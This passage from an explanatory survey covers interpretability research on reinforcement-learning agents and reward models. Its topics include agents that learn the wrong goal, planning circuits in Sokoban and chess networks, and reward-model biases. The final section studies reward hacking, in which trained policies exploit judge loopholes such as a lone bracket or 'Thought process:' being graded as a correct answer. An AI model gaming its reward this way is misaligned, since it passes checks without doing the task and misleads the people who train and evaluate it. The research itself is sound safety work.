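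Mini and colleagues changed just one of the 32,768 activations in that layer, setting one position in one of these channels to a high value, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this effect, they removed the cheese, tried every square as a target, and calculated the average probability the agent gave to each step of the route. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average was 0.65 with one edited channel and 0.70 with all 11. Moving real cheese to the target worked better, so the network probably has other ways of tracking the cheese.

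They also computed a "cheese vector", the activations for a maze with cheese minus those for the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away.

### Did anyone find the wrong goal first?

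Hilton and colleagues did not find this problem, although their network turned out to have it too. When the researchers who had moved the coin tested the published network on their altered levels, the agent also ran past the coin unless it happened to run into it. The altered levels came from a slightly different version of the game, so they were unfamiliar in other ways too. On ordinary levels, the coin had contributed positively to the value estimate, which made it easy to assume that the agent was trying to reach it.

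Hilton and colleagues noticed that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. They point out that if seeing the end should raise the value estimate by 2%, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both give the same estimate unless the coin and the wall appear separately. Their attributions could help distinguish these two possibilities, but only for the critic, and the actor may have learned something else.

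Their blinding method might have exposed the problem without any change to the levels. If the agent had still finished nearly every level after losing its coin feature, it could hardly have been relying on that feature to find its way. But they report edits only for hazards. The test could also have been inconclusive, since the agent could still detect many buzzsaws after the buzzsaw edit.

Mini and colleagues chose their agent because it was already known to pursue the wrong goal. The channels they found track the cheese, the goal its designers intended. Anyone who had found those channels before learning how the agent behaved might well have concluded that training had worked. Mini and colleagues could steer the agent towards the corner, but they didn't identify channels that track it.

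The clearest case of finding the problem before testing on changed levels involves a much simpler agent. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) describes SYMPOL, a method that trains a decision tree as the policy. In a small grid world where the goal and lava never moved, the agent solved the task consistently. The researchers could see from the tree that it hadn't learned the actual task, and tests on changed levels then confirmed this. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) includes the same case. However, the agent got stuck on the changed levels, so by Langosco and colleagues' definition this looks more like a failure of capability than a wrong goal. The grid world was also designed to test for this kind of failure, so the researchers knew what to look for.

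Some researchers doubt that goals can be read from a network at all. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The probes failed, and the paper's explanation is that very different weights can serve the same goal. But the tasks were simple classification problems, and the probes did not use the networks' activations, where the features for coins and cheese were found.

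Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, instead predict an agent's goals from its training. They trained 298 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, some with one target and some with two in succession, and then had them choose between pairs of objects. They fitted a simple score for each object. In about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even among objects they had never seen in training.

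In Brown and Young's model, training on one object also makes similar objects attractive, and some features count more than others. Suppose shape counts four times as much as colour. An agent trained to find a red cross would value a blue cross 4/5 as much as the original target and a red ring 1/5 as much. After fitting the model to agents trained on one target, they could predict the choices of agents trained on two targets. Fitting the model still requires data from agents on changed levels, but not from the agent whose goal is being predicted.

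The feature weights may not carry over to other agents. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to find a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

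## Detecting planning inside agents that play Sokoban and chess

An agent that reaches a goal might plan a route before it moves, or it might react to each new screen with learned habits. Forecasts from a second model, like those for the taxi, can't show which it does, so researchers have to look inside the agent's network.

### What would count as planning

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to choose what to do. In a network, one would therefore look for activations that represent future actions, change when the represented plan would fail, and affect the agent's present action.

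Good play doesn't show that an agent is planning. A chess network could learn that a knight attacking two pieces at once is usually strong, and play such moves without working out what happens next. The agent that Bush and colleagues studied solves more puzzles when it gets extra time before its first move, which is consistent with planning, but a network that relies on heuristics might also need several passes to settle on an answer.

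Internal evidence can also mislead. A competent agent's future moves are partly predictable from the current position, so a heuristic that recognises a familiar pattern may produce activations that correlate with the pattern's later moves. A probe could then decode those moves even though the network never planned them. To rule this out, researchers need interventions that would affect a plan and a heuristic differently.

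### An agent that pushes boxes

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent, called DRC, learned the game by trial and error from rewards. It has no search procedure, and nobody gave it a model of how moves change the board.

The agent's network has three layers, and each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move. Each run is called a tick, and the stored numbers carry over from one tick to the next.

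Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. For both, the possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The researchers got the correct answers by watching the rest of the episode. For each answer k, the probe computes a score

$$l_k=w_k^{\top}g_{x,y}$$

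where g_{x,y} is the list of 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square. A probe has only 160 parameters, too few to work out much by itself.

The probes did far better than similar probes trained on the raw board. That baseline is easy to beat, since a linear probe on one square of the raw board receives only that square's contents. More informatively, adding the eight neighbouring squares helped the raw-board probes considerably but hardly helped the probes trained on the network, so the network must store information about a square's future mostly at that square.

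Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, and the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some arrows were wrong or missing, more often for the agent's path than for the boxes' paths.

### Plans that change

The arrows also change as if the agent were evaluating its plan. In one level, they first point a box down a corridor to a nearby target, where it would block the agent from reaching another box. Over the next few ticks, they change to show a longer route that avoids the corridor. In other levels, the arrows first point two boxes to the same target, then point one of them elsewhere. Bush and colleagues built these levels by hand and chose the examples, so the examples don't show how often the agent corrects a bad plan.

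To measure improvement in the agent's plans over many levels, they made it stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate over those ticks. Accuracy here means agreement with the moves the agent later made, so the result shows that the plan settles but doesn't directly show that it gets better.

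Results from unfamiliar levels are harder to explain by memorised habits. When the researchers removed the agent from the board, the arrows still connected boxes to targets, although in some levels they later disappeared for unknown reasons. The arrows also formed routes in levels with five or six boxes. When a new wall appeared across a planned route mid-episode, the arrows changed to go around it.

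### Inserting a plan

To test whether the arrows affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues added a probe's direction to the network's activations:

$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k$$

Each test level had a short and a long route, either for the agent or for a box. The intervention marked squares on the short route as "never" at every step. It also added one arrow at the start of the long route, which was removed once the agent had followed it. An intervention counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each type, alongside those for random directions of similar size.

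| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Results for the random directions had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so their averages are only rough. Even so, adding the probe directions clearly had the intended effect. If these directions were a by-product of the agent's habits, adding them should have done nothing or disrupted its behavior.

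The researchers inserted only the first arrow of the long route, and in their examples the network filled in the rest of the plan before the agent carried it out. This suggests that the agent did more than react to the short route being marked as "never", which might work like a wall that a purely reactive agent could walk around.

The researchers also saved copies of the agent during training and found that it began to benefit from extra time as the probes became more accurate. This is weaker evidence, since many abilities improve together during training.

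### The circuit that builds the plan

The probes show that the agent has a plan, and the interventions show that the plan affects its actions, but these methods don't explain how the network constructs the plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the construction by analyzing the weights of another DRC agent with the same layout.

They found that they didn't need probes to read the plan. A channel is one of the 32 stored numbers in a layer, taken over all squares. In many channels, a high value at a square means that a box or the agent will move from there in a particular direction. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 are path channels of this kind, including some that combine directions. The network builds a plan from them in four steps:

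1. It activates path channels next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Small grids of weights, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, spread the activation one square further along, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Weaker kernels add turns.
3. Walls and targets contribute negative values, which stop the extension. The same kernels carry negative values back along a path that has hit an obstacle and so erase it.
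4. When several directions compete at a square, they suppress one another until the strongest is left.

In a simplified example, a box is in square 1 of a corridor and its target is square 6. At first, the channel for pushing right is active at square 1 and at square 5, just before the target. One round of extension adds squares 2 and 4, and another adds square 3, which completes the route. If there were a wall at square 4, the negative value there would spread back through squares 3, 2 and 1 and remove the part of the route that starts at the box.

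The kernels contain part of a model of the game, because the shift by one square matches the effect of a push. This is hard to explain if the network only memorised patterns. Because the network applies the same weights at every square, it can build routes in levels it has never seen. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4 to stabilise longer paths, and the agent then solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

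The circuit also explains why the agent prefers short routes, which earn more reward because each step carries a small penalty. A short route connects a box to a target sooner and then suppresses the competing routes, so the agent favors it even though the path channels don't record a route's length. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

The researchers describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. Its internal values leave out the penalty for each step, so they differ from the training reward. The researchers regard this difference as harmless, unlike the wrong goals that agents learned in CoinRun.

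Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the agent's solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels. The plan therefore depends mainly on the channels identified as storing it.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that earlier probes had found a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because the probes also relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan. They compared the two by trying to make the agent take a different action at 10,000 moments of play:

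| What they changed | Agent took the intended action |
|---|---|
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Probe direction for box movement | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Probe direction for agent movement | 20.7% |

The difference is large for agent movement but barely larger than the margins of error for boxes. Bush and colleagues also had much more success with their probes for agent movement, but on levels designed to have two walking routes. In many of the 10,000 moments, the agent is pushing a box, and the agent-movement channels have no effect then.

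The account of the circuit is still incomplete because Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't label 21 of the channels, though they found the main mechanisms in four other trained networks. DRC's plans are surely easier to find because its memory is laid out like the board. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a ResNet, a standard image-recognition architecture, but leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

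### A chess network without its search

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a larger, widely used network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine combines this network with a search through possible moves. They studied the network without the search. It takes one position and gives each legal move a probability, and it plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The network learned to imitate the results of earlier searches, so training favours anything inside it that helps predict what a search would find.

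The network is a transformer with 15 layers and treats each of the 64 squares like a word in a sentence. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and kept 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version didn't, since these were more likely to require looking ahead. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves. If the network looks ahead, it should represent that move somewhere, and h4 is a natural place to look for it.

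To use activation patching, the researchers made a small change to each position that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original run, one square at a time. In layer 10, copying the activation at the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. With the squares of the first move and of the change also excluded, copying the activation at the most influential remaining square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

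One attention head in layer 12 often passes information from the third move's square to the first move's square. When Jenner and colleagues cut this connection, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

They also trained a probe to predict the third move's target square t₃ from the first move's target square t₁. It gives each square y a probability

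$$\Pr(t_3=y\mid t_1)=\text{softmax}_y\bigl(h_y^{\top}U^{\top}V\,h_{t_1}+c\bigr)$$

where h_y is the network's activation at square y, and U, V and c are learned. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. But all the puzzles had one best line that Leela had started correctly, which makes the third move easier to predict than in ordinary play.

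A memorised pattern could explain some of these results. If the network had learned "knight to g6, then rook to h4" as a single unit, h4 would still affect the first move, and a probe could still find it. Another experiment is harder to explain this way. It used attention heads that follow the moves of one type of piece, such as a rook. Jenner and colleagues stopped information from leaving the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the piece that would move there. In 60% of puzzles that continued beyond the third move, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5. Doing the same in the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to consider what a rook could do from h4 before the rook moves there.

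### More moves and more than one line

Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play, so their evidence doesn't meet the second condition for planning. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this and also examined moves further ahead. In longer puzzles, probes predicted the fifth move less accurately than the third. They were less accurate still on the seventh, but did better than probes of a random network.

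How far ahead the network looks seems to depend on the type of position. The fifth move's square mattered a lot when the opponent's fourth move landed on the same square as the third, typically to capture the piece that had just moved there. It mattered very little when the fifth move landed on the same square as the fourth. The head in layer 12 also showed this dependence on captures, and it responded most strongly to positions that would soon end in checkmate.

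These findings could support either reading. The same rule seems to apply whether the capture comes early or late in the line, which suggests that the network reuses a general mechanism. But the mechanism works mainly for certain arrangements of captures, as one might also expect if the network had learned a large stock of tactical patterns.

Cruz tested whether the network considers alternatives using 609 puzzles with two good lines to which the network gave roughly equal chances. Disturbing the activation at the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. This suggests that the network compares where the two lines lead, and it is the best evidence that Leela meets the second condition. But Cruz concludes that the experiments can't definitively separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

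### Correct moves that the network discards

A network can also look ahead and then play a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) switched off the contributions of all layers after a given one to see which move Leela's network would choose at that point. In thousands of puzzles, the top move at an intermediate layer was the winning one, but the top move in the final output was not. About half of these "forgotten puzzles" end in checkmate.

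An intermediate layer might have chosen the winning move by chance, or through a crude bias toward checks and captures. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The third move's square again had an unusually large effect, and probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. They conclude that look-ahead works normally in these positions.

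That claim may be too strong for some of the forgotten puzzles. Cutting the connection in layer 12 changed the network's favourite move in only 29.9% of those where patching had detected look-ahead and the network still favoured the correct move one layer before the end. In the rest, the network may have found the move through other connections or without looking ahead.

The correct moves were mostly checks, captures and sacrifices, and the network tended to replace them with quiet moves. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safety, so they changed the activations in layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. It also solved about a third of the puzzles in a separate test set that no layer had solved, so the change does more than restore discarded answers, perhaps because bold moves are often right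 in puzzles.

The researchers also ran the engine's search on these positions, as in training. On average, 93.1% of the search went to the correct move, so the training objective would have favoured it. A preference for safety that works in ordinary games probably overrides the solution in these unusual positions. Finding look-ahead in an agent's network is therefore not enough to predict what the agent will do.

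### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero's programmers gave it an explicit search, so researchers know that it plans and want to know why it prefers one plan to another. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for the concepts behind its choices, including ones that human players might not know.

For a given position, AlphaZero's search contains the line it chose and others it rejected. The researchers assume that some concept makes the difference and that the network represents it as a direction v. They look for the simplest direction along which the chosen line always scores at least as high as a rejected one:

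$$\min_v\lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ge v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here z_t⁺ and z_t⁻ are the network's activations after t moves of the chosen and the rejected line. If AlphaZero chose a line to make its pieces more active, a direction for piece activity would satisfy these conditions. If it chose the line to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. The full method compares the chosen line with several rejected ones, which branch off at different moves.

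Many directions found in this way apply to only one position or represent ideas that people already know. Schut and colleagues therefore filtered them:

1. They used only positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves.
2. They trained an earlier version of the network, the student, on positions that illustrate a concept, then checked how often it chose AlphaZero's move in new positions of the same kind. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
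3. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction better from positions in AlphaZero's games than from positions in human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Fewer than 2% of the original concepts remained. A student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less on the concept's positions than one taught the concept, which is good evidence that the method finds something teachable. The third filter is less convincing as a test of novelty, because top players may know an idea that rarely appears in their games.

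In the final test, four of the world's top grandmasters, including former world champions, tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions, and all four did better when tested again. In one position, most players would capture a pawn with a rook near the enemy king, whereas AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board.

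The study had only four participants, so it shows that such learning is possible but not how large the effect usually is. It also measured agreement with AlphaZero on selected positions, not whether the grandmasters played better in games. They may have learned the concepts, or they may have learned to expect surprising quiet moves from AlphaZero, which would also raise their scores. Teaching other grandmasters with random positions from AlphaZero's games could help distinguish these explanations, and the same comparison worked well for the student network.

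## Interpreting the reward model

A chess network can learn from wins and losses, but a chatbot's answer to a question about tax or grief has no such result. Developers therefore often train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and use its scores as the reward when training the chatbot. If the reward model scores a bad kind of answer too highly, the chatbot can learn to give that kind of answer regularly.

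A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. Its developers replace the output layer that predicts the next word with one that returns a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. In the Bradley–Terry model, the standard choice, the probability that someone prefers y₁ to y₂ is the logistic function of the difference in scores:

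$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the network to make the choices that people made as probable as possible.

A reward model is a ranker, with the prompt as the query and the responses as the documents. Its scores then serve as the reward for an agent, the chatbot, whose action is its response. Explaining a reward model therefore involves the difficulties of both ranking and reinforcement learning.

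### Scores without a zero point

Add any amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt. It cancels in every comparison:

$$[r(x,y_1)+c(x)]-[r(x,y_2)+c(x)]=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

Suppose people compared two poems written for one prompt and two recipes written for another. Here are the scores from two invented reward models:

| | Poem A | Poem B | Probability of preferring A | Recipe C | Recipe D | Probability of preferring C |
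|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.73 |
| Model 2 | 12.0 | 10.5 | 0.82 | −1.0 | −2.0 | 0.73 |

The two models fit the human choices equally well, although the first scores both recipes above both poems and the second does the opposite. Nobody compared a poem with a recipe, so the data can't be used to tell which model is right.

The added amount makes no difference to the ideal chatbot either. Developers usually maximise the reward minus a penalty for straying from the original language model π₀, and the best policy for that objective is

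$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where β sets the strength of the reward and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding c(x) multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor.

An attribution for a single score can therefore be misleading. If the second model adds 10 whenever the prompt contains the word "poem", SHAP would give that word most of the credit for poem A's score of 12, though the word has no effect on which poem wins. Explaining the difference between the two poems' scores avoids this problem, as in a pairwise explanation of a ranking. Words in the prompt can still get credit for the difference if they change it. "Short", for example, might widen the lead of a four-line poem over a forty-line one.

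### Different rewards, same best policy

Agents that act over many steps have a further ambiguity. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied rewards of the form

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where s′ is the next state and Φ, the potential, assigns any number to each state. This is called potential-based shaping. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

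$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't influence where it starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling, no other change to the reward is safe in every environment.

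When a chatbot gets one score for a whole response, the episode has one step. Shaping then only subtracts Φ(x), so the amount c(x) in the poems and recipes example is a special case of shaping.

For example, a robot at a junction can turn left for a reward of 4, or turn right and collect 10 on the third step. The discount factor is 0.9. The junction has a potential of 8.1, and the next two states on the right have potentials of 9 and 10.

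| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 4 | −4.1 |
| Turn right | 0 | 0 |
| Second step on the right | 0 | 0 |
| Third step, reaching the prize | 10 | 0 |
| Return from going left | 4 | −4.1 |
| Return from going right | 8.1 | 0 |

Going right is better by 4.1 under both rewards, but the first looks like a prize at the end of the right-hand corridor and the second like a penalty for turning left. Saliency maps of the two could differ just as much. The potential may depend on anything in the state, such as the colour of a wall, and a saliency map of the shaped reward would then highlight the wall even though it has no bearing on where the robot should go.

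### Simplifying a reward before displaying it

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, turn this freedom into a tool. Before displaying a reward, they search for the simplest one that shaping can reach:

$$\min_{\Phi}\;\mathbb{E}\,f\bigl(r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\bigr)$$

With f(z) = |z| or log(1 + |z|), the search favours rewards that are close to zero on most steps, so a reader has only a few steps to examine. Another version favours rewards that change little from one step to the next. The potential can be a small neural network trained by gradient descent. The method only needs to query the original reward.

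The simplest reward isn't always the most informative. In the robot example, the absolute rewards add up to 14 in the original and 4.1 in the shaped version, which is the lowest total possible for any equivalent reward. The first version of f would therefore select a reward that hides the prize. Jenner and Gleave recommend using several measures of simplicity and letting the user choose among the results.

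Jenner and Gleave tested the method in a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 1 at a goal. When they disguised this reward by shaping it with the distance to the goal or with random potentials, the method recovered something close to the original. It did much less well on rewards learned from comparisons or demonstrations in the same grid, which still looked noisy. In a task where a car has to climb a hill, the learned rewards became clearly simpler, though some noise remained. Jenner and Gleave think this noise is probably real error in the learned reward, since shaping can't remove it, in which case showing it is useful.

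Equivalent rewards have the same best policy, but a training run may not find it. Reward shaping can make learning much easier or harder, so an agent trained on the original reward may behave differently from one trained on the simplified version.

### Every one-word answer

Comparing many responses to a single prompt avoids the problem of the missing zero point. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The four models built on Google's Gemma 2 each scored about 256,000 tokens, and the six built on Meta's Llama 3 family each scored about 128,000. The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and nine were among the top twenty on the RewardBench leaderboard.

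The average score was −30.4 for one model and +16.6 for another, so the absolute level of a score means little. The rankings also differed, even between two models from the same developer. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. The Llama-based model gave its highest scores to "freedom" and its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code.

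The reward models gave some of their lowest scores to words for groups of people. In the Llama-based model, "homosexuals" ranked second to last in the whole vocabulary. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear disproportionately in the unsafe responses that people reject, and that the models therefore learn to penalise the words themselves.

The human baseline came from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 people had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things with Wikipedia pages. Kendall's tau between the human ranking and a model's ranking averaged 0.29, compared with 0.55 between two models. People ranked "Black people" around 200th out of more than 7,000 items, but its average rank across the models was 6,591. "Unconditional love" ranked first in five models, and "Sports bra" ranked first in one. Some disagreement between the models and the website's users is expected,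 because the users aren't a representative sample, saw pictures, and answered a slightly different question. The disagreements between models are harder to justify, since all ten were given the same question and are meant to represent human preferences.

When the prompt asked for the best thing, the models' scores distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, though the reversal was clear in only five of the ten models. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. Christian and colleagues compare this to people's preference for the familiar, but once they controlled for how positive the words were, the effect for the "best" prompt remained significant in only two models.

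One-word answers are an odd test for models that usually score paragraphs. A low score for "homosexuals" as an answer to what the greatest thing ever is doesn't show how the model would score a thoughtful answer about gay rights. Christian and colleagues therefore also used an optimisation algorithm to find longer strings with extreme scores. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the best single token scored 4.6, while a three-token string made of two asterisks, "LIFE" and a full stop scored 9.4. Two asterisks mark bold text in the formatting language Markdown, so a preference for formatting may have contributed to the higher score.

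A follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), traced part of the disagreement to the language models that reward models start from. The researchers used 54 prompts to test how reward models score words that psychologists had sorted by theme. Llama-based reward models gave higher scores to words about achievement and ability, while Gemma-based ones gave higher scores to words about love and friendship. The original language models differed in the same way before any preference training. When the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data, the difference was surprisingly durable. Studying only the human comparisons would therefore miss one cause of the disagreement.

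### Inside the reward model

Other biases do seem to come from the comparisons. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) cites evidence that people chose the longer response in 56% to 63% of pairs in open datasets, and that reward models turn this mild preference into a strong one. Researchers have looked for such biases in the reward model's activations.

The last step of a reward model makes this easier than in a chatbot. The score is r = w·h + b, where h is the final activation vector and w is a fixed list of weights. Suppose a sparse autoencoder rewrites h as a sum of features with activations fᵢ and directions dᵢ. One response's lead over another is then approximately

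$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\approx\sum_i\bigl[f_i(y_1)-f_i(y_2)\bigr]\,(w\cdot d_i)$$

If a feature for bullet points has an activation of 3 in the first response and 0 in the second, and w·d is 0.4, it accounts for 1.2 points of the first response's lead. Anything that contributes equally to both responses cancels out. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model with a built-in autoencoder, so that its scores depend on a small number of such features.

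In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used autoencoders to remove reward models' preference for formatting. They had a language model write 500 answers in Markdown, each with a plain-text copy in the same words. They then looked for features whose activation rose reliably with the formatting, and set the ten best to zero whenever the reward model scored a response. This raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models on the hard section of the RM-Bench test, where style works against the better answer.

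Sun and colleagues conclude that formatting features are concentrated in the first few layers, but they searched only the first ten. Their autoencoders came from the original Llama model and reconstructed the reward models' later layers badly, so the experiment can't show whether those layers also contain formatting features.

Researchers can also test explanations without an autoencoder, by editing the responses. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that proposes reasons for a reward model's preference, edits the responses to test each reason, and keeps the reasons that hold up. From 50 pairs of responses, the method produced six suspected biases, including biases toward redundant elaboration and prestigious language. Fine-tuning on data built from these biases improved three reward models on two tests of bias.

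Attribution inside the network has been less reliable. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared two ways of measuring how much each of a reward model's 64 attention and MLP layers matters: the layer's direct contribution to w·h, and activation patching between the preferred and the rejected response. The two measures disagreed, with rank correlations averaging −0.26 for one reward model and −0.03 for another. In one comparison, the last MLP had the largest direct contribution but almost no effect when patched, whereas patching the first MLP had a very large effect.

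These averages come from only three pairs of responses per model. The disagreement is also less surprising than it sounds, because patching the first MLP gives all the later layers information about a different text. A large effect there doesn't show that the first MLP itself evaluates the response.

Nadaf also added directions for concepts such as agreement and verbosity to one model's activations, and the reward rose linearly with the amount added. The slopes are all close to 2.9 times the cosine between the concept's direction and w. Simple multiplication would produce the same result if the directions were added near the output, so this experiment probably provides little evidence beyond the cosines. Steering a recommender towards science fiction is weak evidence for the same reason.

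### Which flaws will a policy exploit?

The main practical reason to explain a reward model is to find out what a chatbot trained on it will learn to exploit. The formula for the best policy suggests that the reward alone isn't enough to predict this, because the formula multiplies e^{βr} by π₀, the probability that the original model would write the response. With β = 1, a 5-point lead in reward multiplies a response's odds relative to its rival by about 150. A strange string that the original model would write once in a billion attempts is still extremely rare after that increase.

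Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this idea with language models as judges, which accept or reject answers to mathematics problems instead of giving scores learned from pairs. Such judges sometimes accept a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. The researchers measured how often each judge accepted 14 such patterns and how often the policy produced them before reinforcement learning. The product gives a pattern's exposure, the number of rewarded responses to expect at each training step:

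$$\text{exposure}=N\times P(\text{policy produces it})\times P(\text{judge accepts it})$$

With N = 256 responses per step, a pattern that makes up 3% of responses and fools the judge half the time has an exposure of 3.8. One that makes up 0.5% and fools the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of 1.2.

The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the judge accepted that pattern most often in only 6. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues chose two patterns so that the one with higher exposure was lower on one of exposure's two factors (how often the policy produces a pattern and how often the judge accepts it). Exposure predicted the winner in all six. In four of these runs, the judge accepted the losing pattern more often, but the policy produced the winner 3.6 to 5.6 times as often.

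The judge's flaws mattered more later in training. In three of those four runs, the losing pattern had replaced the winner by the end. Once most responses contain the same trick, they all earn the same reward, and a trick that the judge accepts more often becomes more common. Knowing the judge alone may therefore help more in predicting how a long run ends than how it starts.

Exploitation also depended on problem difficulty. It occurred only on hard problems, where the policy rarely earned a reward by solving them and a successful exploit stood out from other attempts.

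The 1.5-billion-parameter policy in this experiment almost never produced these patterns by itself, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples of them. Without this step, the policy exploited nothing within 300 training steps. The results only show which known pattern becomes most common when a small model already produces several, and a larger model might find flaws that nobody listed. *SimHack* (2026) adds that the starting policy alone doesn't predict when exploitation will take over, because the same policy can reach that point at very different times under different training recipes.

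None of this tests whether sparse autoencoders or attribution can predict exploitation. Lyu and colleagues measured the judges' behaviour but didn't examine their internals. To test this directly, Nadaf proposes training a reward model with one aspect of quality left out of its evaluation, predicting from the reward model which aspect will suffer, and then training a policy to check the prediction. Nadaf hasn't run this test, and there seems to be no published result of this kind as of autumn 2026.

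*IR³* (2026) describes the reverse approach, which reconstructs a reward from a trained policy and uses a sparse autoencoder to split that reward into features. This could help developers repair a chatbot that has learned to exploit its reward, but it comes too late to prevent the problem. The method also has to infer the reward from behaviour, and more than one reward can explain the same behaviour. For example, the CoinRun agent's behaviour in training fitted two rewards equally well.
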